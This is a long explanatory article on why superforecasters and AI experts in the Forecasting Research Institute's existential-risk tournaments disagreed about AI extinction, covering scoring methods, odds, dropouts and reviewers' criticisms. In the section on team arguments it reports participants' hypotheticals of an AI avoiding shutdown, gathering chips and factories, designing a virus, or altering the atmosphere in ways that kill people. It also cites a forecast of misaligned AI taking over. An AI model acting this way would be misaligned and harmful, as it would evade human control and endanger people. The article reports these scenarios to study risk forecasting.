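# Why superforecasters and AI experts did not converge on the risk of AI extinction

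## Superforecasters, domain experts and forecasts that cannot yet be scored

Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events more accurately than nearly all other forecasters over many scored questions. Domain experts know one field in depth, such as epidemiology, nuclear proliferation or AI. In 2022 researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, brought both groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers were to kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by 2100, and they were given incentives to persuade one another. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and months of discussion hardly changed that. In 2023 FRI tried again with a smaller group whose members held more extreme views and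 had more time to talk, but they did not converge either.

Each group has something in its favour. Neither has a track record that reaches anywhere near 2100.

### Where superforecasters come from

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters answered with a percentage chance and could revise it until the question closed.

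IARPA scored forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst score, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

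After the first year the team picked out the top 2%, 60 people, and put them in five groups of twelve. Their scores did not move back towards the average, as would be expected if luck had produced them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the first week of a question these superforecasters averaged 0.25, against 0.40 for ordinary teams with training in probability and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, when most of the news was available, the figures were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. Some of that lead may come from working with other superforecasters, since the researchers selected and grouped them at the same time.

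The 199 questions of the project's first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. These short horizons made it possible to identify superforecasters. A participant in the project estimates in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one, and that building such a record took nine months.

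How often forecasters updated their beliefs was the best single behavioural predictor of their accuracy, so superforecasters, if anything, change their minds readily. When Mellers and colleagues rounded superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points, accuracy fell. This is good evidence that superforecasters can tell 60% from 70%, but no evidence that they can tell one in a hundred from one in a thousand, and most of the dispute over AI extinction is about probabilities that small.

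### What domain experts can claim instead

Experts can claim to understand what produces the outcome, but how much that helps a forecast depends on the subject. In Tetlock's best-known study of expert political judgment, published in 2005, experts did better than random guessing but struggled to beat simple extrapolation or well-read people from other fields. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) corrects the study's reputation for showing that experts predict no better than chance. The 2005 study had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

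The 2024 paper scores long-range forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups which countries would openly become nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The answers could be scored by 2022. Specialists were clearly more accurate on nuclear proliferation, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others (on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better). They were no more accurate on borders, with 0.097 against 0.092, and as the horizon lengthened, errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors on proliferation. Tetlock and his co-authors had expected proliferation specialists to exaggerate the risk, because alarm makes their own field look important. Both groups overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but the specialists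 overestimated it less.

This is about the best available evidence on expertise in long-range forecasting, but it is limited. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. The non-specialists were not superforecasters. Still, it is evidence against expecting generalists with good track records to beat specialists over every time horizon.

Shortly before the XPT, two of its organisers and a co-author set out their guesses about how each group would perform in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). They expected superforecasters to predict more accurately and specialists to be better at naming the early events that signal a coming danger. They also suspected that specialists would predict too many events that fit their theories and would be slow to notice when things went another way.

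### Why nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time

A scoring rule can reward accuracy only once the answer is known. For a question about 2100, that is more than seventy years away, and if humanity dies out, no one will be left to pay the most accurate forecasters. The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Good Judgment forecasters learned from their mistakes because their questions kept closing, but people forecasting the end of the century can't learn this way. Tetlock's 2005 study found that accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", people who reason from one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own field. He attributed this to delayed feedback, which leaves forecasters freer to follow their theory and ignore the data.

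Some predictions made decades ago have come due, but using them to avoid the wait is difficult. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined historical long-range forecasts and found that many were worded too imprecisely to judge true or false. The data needed to check the others can be hard to find or lost.

Long horizons also bring an error of their own. If the chance of an event is *f* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

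1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If *f* is 1% and *T* is 100, the cumulative risk is 63.4%. People who do not calculate this tend to use the yearly figure for the whole century and answer near 1%, or add up the yearly figures and answer 100%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the yearly risk and still give very different forecasts for 2100.

### Reciprocal scoring

Two partial remedies are to score short-run events that bear on the long-run one, and to score forecasters against each other. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do the second. The method splits people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot confer, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast, which is known within days.

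Here is an invented case. The question is how likely a pandemic is to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The three members of Team B say 3%, 6% and 8%, so their median is 6%. Each member of Team A receives $100, less $4 for every squared percentage point of distance from 6, and never less than nothing. Ines said 5%. She is one point off and gets $96. Tom said 2%, which is four points off; four squared is 16, so he loses $64 and keeps $36. A third member said 12% and gets nothing. (Karger and his co-authors make the prize inversely proportional to the squared distance, which has the same effect with messier sums.)

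These payments depend on matching what the other team says, not on the truth about pandemics, so the scheme works only if the best way to guess the other team's answer is to work out the right one. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this hope using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. The most accurate answer is a Schelling point if everyone expects everyone else to try hard, but there are others. If all the forecasters lazily answer zero, they match each other perfectly and all get paid. Karger and his co-authors show that the lazy solution fails if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work, and if they all believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer.

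They also give a small model. A forecaster submits *f*. She cares about the truth, θ, with weight α, and the prize gives her a reason, with weight π, to be near the others' average, *m*. Her best choice is

*f* = [α / (α + π)] × (her estimate of θ) + [π / (α + π)] × (her estimate of *m*)

If a forecaster thinks the others have evidence as good and as unbiased as her own, she expects their estimate to match hers, and she reports her honest belief. But if Tom believes the risk is 2%, expects the others to say 6%, and cares equally about reporting his true belief and winning the prize for matching them, he reports 4%, which is neither his own estimate nor the one he expects from them.

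That weakness matters a great deal for AI. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues warn that the logic fails when one team can rely on a stereotype of the other, such as by mirroring the supposed obsessions of "China hawks". Superforecasters and AI experts are in a similar position once each group knows which one gives the higher numbers. A forecaster who correctly predicts the other group's median has then shown that they understand the group, but not that they know anything about 2100. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception. They call the method a silver standard, to use alongside scores from real outcomes, and suggest asking forecasters for both their own beliefs and their predictions of others' beliefs.

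The evidence that reciprocal scoring produces honest work comes from questions with quick answers. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters closely, and a third group prizes awarded by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes. So reciprocal scoring makes people try about as hard as accuracy prizes do, at least over three or four weeks, but no one has been able to test this over eighty years.

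### Odds, and why a small gap can be a large one

Most forecasts in this dispute are low, and odds measure the distance between low probabilities better than percentage points do. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 4% is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24.

Take four invented forecasters:

| Pair | Forecasts | Gap in percentage points | Odds | Ratio of the odds |
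|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% and 53.8% | 3.8 | 1 to 1 and 1.16 to 1 | about 1.2 |
| Second | 0.2% and 4% | 3.8 | 1 to 499 and 1 to 24 | about 21 |

The first two people agree for all practical purposes, but the second two do not. With eight billion people alive, a 0.2% chance of extinction means 16 million expected deaths, and a 4% chance means 320 million.

By Bayes' rule, news that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not doubles a person's odds. That news would move the second pair to about 0.4% and 7.7%. Both would be more worried, and the gap in percentage points would nearly double, but the ratio of their odds would still be 21. Evidence that two people interpret in the same way doesn't change that ratio, so they can converge only if something changes their odds by different factors.

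Decision-makers need to know the absolute size of a risk as well as the ratio. The 2022 report points out that halving a risk of one in a thousand saves far more than halving a risk of one in a hundred thousand, although the ratio is the same.

The Brier score differs little between two low probabilities when the event doesn't happen. If no catastrophe comes, a forecaster who said 4% scores 0.0032 and one who said 0.2% scores almost zero, a difference that would have little effect on an average that included ordinary questions. This is one reason Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic rule for existential risks, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

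Very small probability estimates may also be poor measures of what forecasters believe. People tend to overweight a tiny probability when someone asks about it and to ignore it otherwise. In the 1988 and 1997 exercises, Tetlock and colleagues let people answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. Finer scales help with that, but Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Part of a twentyfold gap between two people's forecasts could come from their giving different probabilities for much the same level of concern.

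### Adversarial collaboration

When scores cannot settle a dispute, the opponents can try to resolve it together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for this. Two people with competing views work in good faith to devise experiments and discussions that would clarify the question, and aim for a conclusion that both can sign. According to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the two sides in Kahneman's own example could not agree for eight years, even though they had experiments to argue from. The post calls for a similar collaboration on AI risk, but says that if it fails, a likely cause is that both sides rely heavily on thought experiments.

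Karger and colleagues consider it central to the idea that the parties agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. This guards against explaining away an awkward result, and it can be useful even if nobody changes their mind, because each side has to turn its general outlook into predictions that can fail. Tetlock had tried the idea himself in 2013, when he began a joint paper with Nassim Taleb, a critic of forecasting who argues that institutions should make themselves robust to shocks instead of estimating their probability. They never finished it, partly because Tetlock thought institutions would still need estimates to decide which shocks to prepare for first. The two men never compared probabilities because they disagreed too much about whether to use them at all.

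### What the tournament put to the test

The XPT was based on an expectation that most people would share. If two informed people give different probabilities for the same event, and both want to be right, each has a reason to think that the other knows something. When they explain themselves, they can share what they know and discard the weaker arguments, so their estimates should move closer together (a theorem in game theory states a strict form of this). They may not reach agreement, and any estimate they agree on may be wrong. They should move further towards each other if money rewards accuracy and good explanations.

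In their 2022 report, the organisers imagine two factions with the same values, one putting the chance that new weapons will outpace defences at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 999 in 1,000, and suggest that reciprocal scoring should in theory bring their estimates together. They also proposed rewarding an explanation by how much it improves its readers' forecasts. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% and the event then happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the writer earns credit for the difference. No one can yet compute that credit for forecasts about 2100, so no one can use it to tell whether a persuasive argument is also correct. The organisers could still observe whether people changed their forecasts, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially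 shifted the other.

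## The 2022 tournament: design, forecasts and how little they moved

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reverses these numbers, as does a post on the AI forecasts that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological risks with FRI, gives them correctly. The tournament's working paper, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), lists 80 experts by field: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate. The table in Hadshar's post also has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

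### Who took part

The superforecasters came from the Good Judgment tournaments. To find experts, the organisers wrote to groups working on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most relevant backgrounds. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading labs, graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

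In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. The working paper does not claim that the experts represent their fields, and critics have objected to the choice of experts.

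### Four stages and three kinds of reward

The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate future biological risks. Some would resolve within three years, others in about ten, and others in thirty years or more.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated and forecast again. In the fourth, participants also exchanged views with other teams and submitted their final forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Participants argued in written comment threads, and each team produced a "rationale", a summary of its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

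The solo forecasts record what each person believed before hearing anyone else. Because people had already heard their own side's arguments in the second stage, a shift in the third stage would suggest that the other side had told them something new.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid participants for accuracy on questions up to 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for predicting what both the experts and the superforecasters would say, a skill FRI calls intersubjective accuracy. It also gave prizes for good rationales. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasively and predicted others' forecasts well. FRI wanted to find out whether those two skills are early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

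FRI left the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about information hazards, meaning facts or ideas that could help someone do harm. It asked these questions once, in a survey afterwards, so there is no way to compare how opinions on AI and on pathogens moved over the four stages.

### What counted as catastrophe and extinction

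In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people today, within five years. Extinction means that humanity dies out or fewer than 5,000 people remain. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

These definitions leave out much of what worries people about AI. If AI systems took control of the world but left most people alive, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, but he counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so his estimate is not comparable with the XPT's. Nor is a forecast by 13 members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would take over by 2100, provided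 that no other catastrophe came first. The difference in definitions probably does not explain the whole gap between 25% and the superforecasters' numbers, so a good forecasting record does not by itself lead people to think the risk is low.

### The forecasts for 2100

The figures below are medians, except for the odds ratios, which are calculated from the medians. In the first two rows, "experts" means all the experts in the tournament, and in the other rows it means the specialists in that risk.

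| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |

The AI experts' 3% forecast for extinction from AI is odds of about 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, so the two groups differed by a factor of about eight. In the 2024 interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI, but those are the figures for extinction from any cause.

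Most of the eightfold gap between the groups' extinction forecasts also appears in their forecasts of AI catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that AI experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. These figures are rough, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people, and because humanity could in principle die out too slowly to count as a catastrophe. But they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would ever kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone.

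The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points: the gap is 2.62 points for extinction from AI and 0.48 for extinction from nuclear war. But their odds differ by a factor of 7.5 on nuclear war, almost the same as on AI. The factors are similar even though the nuclear specialists were a different and much smaller group than the AI specialists and knew a field with decades of history. An explanation of the disagreement based only on facts about AI would not account for the nuclear gap.

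The superforecasters' median forecasts were 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 1% for one from a natural pathogen. Their medians for extinction were 0.01% and 0.0018%, respectively. FRI ranks the gaps between superforecasters and experts in percentage points, and the gap on biological risks falls between those on nuclear and AI risks.

Despite their reputation as sceptics, superforecasters gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than any other source in the tournament. They thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest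 share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave slightly higher priority to nuclear risk in dividing the $50 billion. The groups therefore had similar spending priorities even though their estimates of the chance of AI extinction differed eightfold.

The gap depends heavily on the date:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
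| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ratio of the odds | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio of the odds | 200 | 37 | 8 |

AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in 5,000, 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million. The ratio was smaller for later dates, which may be because superforecasters expected dangerous AI to arrive later. Forecasters may also have trouble telling tiny probabilities apart, and if so, the 2030 ratio is close to meaningless.

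A survey after the tournament offers some support for the first reason. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation, had arrived by 2070. Among the people who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' odds fell from about 9 times the superforecasters' odds to about 6 times. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, and the ratio of the odds was only 2.4. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, so part of their low estimate for extinction came from doubt that such systems would exist in time. But only 23 experts answered the AGI questions, and the survey did not define extinction.

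### What the teams argued about

In their rationales, many forecasters who gave low probabilities began with the definition of extinction. They argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be very hard because people live everywhere. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation. It argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt them down. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate.

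Participants with higher risk estimates replied that the AI might cause extinction without trying to kill anyone. For instance, it might lower the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Living somewhere remote would give people little protection from such changes. The strength of the Sahara argument therefore depends on whether one expects an AI to kill people deliberately or as a side effect, and participants had no data showing which to expect.

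Participants also disagreed about whether humans could fight back. An AI preparing an attack would need chips, mines and robot factories, and one team thought the armed forces of the US, Russia, China and others would act against it while it was still trying to get these resources. Others thought AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody would have time to respond. Some participants feared that an AI could design a virus, and others answered that making one that works also takes a lot of laboratory experiments.

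The history of AI did little to resolve the disagreement, because both sides could fit it to their view. Sceptics cited bold forecasts of AGI that had failed, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their opponents cited recent systems that had improved faster than experts predicted. Some sceptics accepted this but said that progress on narrow tasks is not progress towards general intelligence.

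### How little anyone moved

The halfway point, in odds, between the two groups' final estimates of the risk of extinction from AI was about 1.1%. To reach it, superforecasters would have had to nearly triple their estimate, and AI experts would have had to cut theirs to a little over a third of its value. Nothing like this happened at any stage. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the tournament changed few minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuasion.

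The finding about active participants is more informative than the final medians, because many people left early. About 34% of those who began did not finish, with 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropping out, which left about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. The superforecasters' medians on AI come from 88 people, so they must include forecasts from some who had left. Anyone who quit before the third stage never debated the other group and could not have been persuaded by it. Including their forecasts would make the medians shift less than the forecasts of the people who stayed. Some of those who stayed blamed the lack of convergence on limited contact between the groups, but if arguments had been changing people's minds, the change should have been visible among the participants who engaged most.

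Members of the same group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, but one of them answered 21.9% in the first stage, and the standard deviation across the group was 2.6 percentage points, thousands of times the median. A few very high answers are enough to produce a standard deviation that large. Between five and eight superforecasters entered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions. Some may have been rounding, but no evidence can change a forecast that is truly zero, because Bayes' rule updates a forecast by multiplying its odds, which stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

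In the 2025 journal version, Karger and colleagues say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This is reasonable evidence of bias among the most worried. It explains the whole tournament less well, since superforecasters did not move either, and people with an accurate view of the long-run danger could also make alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

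### Agreement on the near future

Participants mostly agreed about near-term AI progress. The researchers found surprisingly high agreement between the people most and least concerned about AI risk on 45 shorter-run indicators. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. The experts generally expected such milestones somewhat sooner and gave higher probabilities to very large economic effects, such as extremely fast growth.

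Five years is a real difference when the dates are only eight and thirteen years away, but it is small next to an eightfold gap in odds, and it is hard to see how it could produce that gap. Early results did not show which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

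A person's forecasts on other risks were a better guide to their view of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This could be because some people believe the world is fragile, so that most large shocks could end very badly, or because some people give higher numbers than others for the same level of concern, whatever the risk. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

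### Predicting other people's forecasts

Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates for every source of risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth on this measure with all participants. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Within the top fifth, the experts' median odds were less than three times the superforecasters'.

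Superforecasters predicted other people's forecasts better than experts did. This would be a strong reason to believe their low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts were also good at predicting what will happen by 2100. FRI says they might be, and cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also do well on short-range questions. But FRI also gives a reason to doubt this. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters came out ahead because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

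The scoring method could also favour sceptics. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose Maria, who thinks extinction very unlikely, guesses that the superforecasters' median is 0.01%, while Paul, who is very worried, guesses 10%. The actual median is 0.38%, so Maria is off by 0.37 percentage points and Paul by 9.62. Paul does far worse under a scoring rule that measures error in percentage points, although Maria's guess is further off by the ratio of the odds. Because most forecasts are close to zero, someone can do well on such a rule by giving low answers, without understanding what others think.

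This does not explain why five of the AI experts had both high scores and low estimates, except that people with low estimates would be more likely to get high scores. Five people are also too few to support a conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Reciprocal scoring could also have affected the main forecasts. Participants entered their own beliefs separately from their predictions of others' answers, which removed the most direct reason to move their own forecasts towards the group's. But a participant could still have earned the long-run reward by learning that AI experts say 3%, without asking whether the experts had good grounds for it.

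### Percentages or odds

The most serious doubt about the measurement comes from a survey that FRI ran alongside the tournament. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Some estimated extinction risk as a percentage, and others as odds in the form "1 in X". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that a percentage scale makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds make them think of lotteries. If so, the format might partly explain the experts' 3%. An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it probably affected the tournament less, because most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter agreed that the effect would be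 smaller for both groups but pointed out that the original effect was a factor of a million, so even a much smaller one could be enormous.

The format may not have been responsible. The people answering in odds also saw examples of very unlikely events, and another commenter thought these examples had lowered their answers. The commenter proposed giving both groups a mixture of likely and unlikely examples, from coin tosses to deaths by lightning, to see whether the format or the examples mattered.

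The question format can help explain the gap between the groups only if it affects them differently. If answering in odds made everyone's estimate ten times lower, experts would say about 0.3% and superforecasters about 0.04%, still roughly an eightfold difference. The gap would disappear if the experts' estimates fell by a factor eight times larger than the superforecasters'. The employee's reply makes it plausible that the effect differs, since superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but it doesn't indicate by how much. The survey is therefore a strong reason to doubt the absolute level of anyone's forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt the gap between the groups.

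In FRI's results, the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up, and the forecasters may have had other dangers in mind. Still, this twofold discrepancy within one group is some reason for caution when interpreting the eightfold difference between superforecasters and AI experts.

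### What the reviewers objected to

The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public reviews of research, released an evaluation of the working paper on 29 July 2024. A second, *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), followed on 1 August. According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison by the language model Claude, the criticisms concerned the definition of expertise, the lack of training for participants, the dropouts, and the possibility that seeing earlier forecasts had anchored participants. The reviewers also wanted more statistical work, including an analysis of how much the answers depended on one another.

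One of their complaints was that the confidence intervals do not capture the uncertainty properly. FRI's intervals show how precisely its sample estimated each group's median, not how sure the forecasters were of their answers. For extinction from any cause, the top of the interval was only two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. The interval would be narrow even if every forecaster were deeply unsure, provided that their best guesses clustered around the same value. It helps to check whether the two groups really differed, but not to judge how close either is to the truth.

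The authors did not reply to the evaluations in writing. The closest they come to an answer is in the journal version, where, according to Claude, they compare their design with the Delphi method. In a Delphi exercise, participants forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and forecast again. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and the authors concede that this may have been a mistake, because people find it harder to abandon a position they have taken in public. This could explain some of the stubbornness on both sides, and a future tournament could test it by hiding only some participants' names. The journal version also made the data available. The Unjournal says that several of its larger suggestions, such as further statistical inference, are not in the paper, but accepts that its reviewers may have been wrong to ask for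 them.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the forecasts closed. FRI has not asked the participants to keep updating, so the medians reflect what they thought before most people had used a capable chatbot. Hadshar gives the closing date and says that FRI plans to repeat the tournament.

The participants did know about language models, however. One team described in its rationale how GPT-3, from 2020, had picked up simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. Another mentioned PaLM and Minerva, two Google systems from 2022, and argued that researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by then. People were already debating whether these systems would keep improving, and ChatGPT made the debate more vivid for those who had not been following it, who probably included more superforecasters than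 AI experts.

The release would have closed the eightfold gap only if it had multiplied the superforecasters' odds by a factor eight times as large as the experts'. FRI could find out only by asking people again after they had seen the new systems, which it did in 2023 with a smaller group.

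## The 2023 adversarial collaboration and the test of better understanding

Several people blamed the XPT's format for the lack of convergence. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote in March 2023 that his team's engagement seemed to decline as the tournament went on, with fewer comments and chat messages. On the Effective Altruism Forum he added that he had often updated his beliefs in conversation, but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread where people don't reply in real time. During the tournament he kept wanting to set up calls to examine assumptions and disagreements.

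Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, doubted the experts. In an account quoted at length by the blog Astral Codex Ten, he said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He also thought the organisers had included too many questions for people to persuade each other effectively. They asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59, while he would have kept to a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success in persuading anyone was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected the man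 had similar doubts that they never discussed.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He suspected this was true even of some AI experts, if their work was in an area such as building robot arms. He thought that even a smart person could not absorb the topic in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. He still concluded that the disagreement was real, and after reading the results he lowered his own estimate of the risk from 33% to between 20% and 25%.

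If these critics were right, closer contact, better advocates and more time on the arguments should have brought the forecasts together. FRI tried all three in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) presents the study as partly a test of such criticisms, although McCluskey and Alexander published theirs only in July 2023, after the study ended.

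### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

FRI chose 11 people for each side. The skeptical group came from XPT participants who had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Many would not call themselves skeptics. One, under the alias Gus, said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

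For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and could explain why. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI, such as those at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several members of the concerned group had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so both groups included good forecasters.

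The two groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that starts before 2100 and keeps world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition is broader than the XPT's definition of extinction, but both exclude an AI takeover that most people survive.

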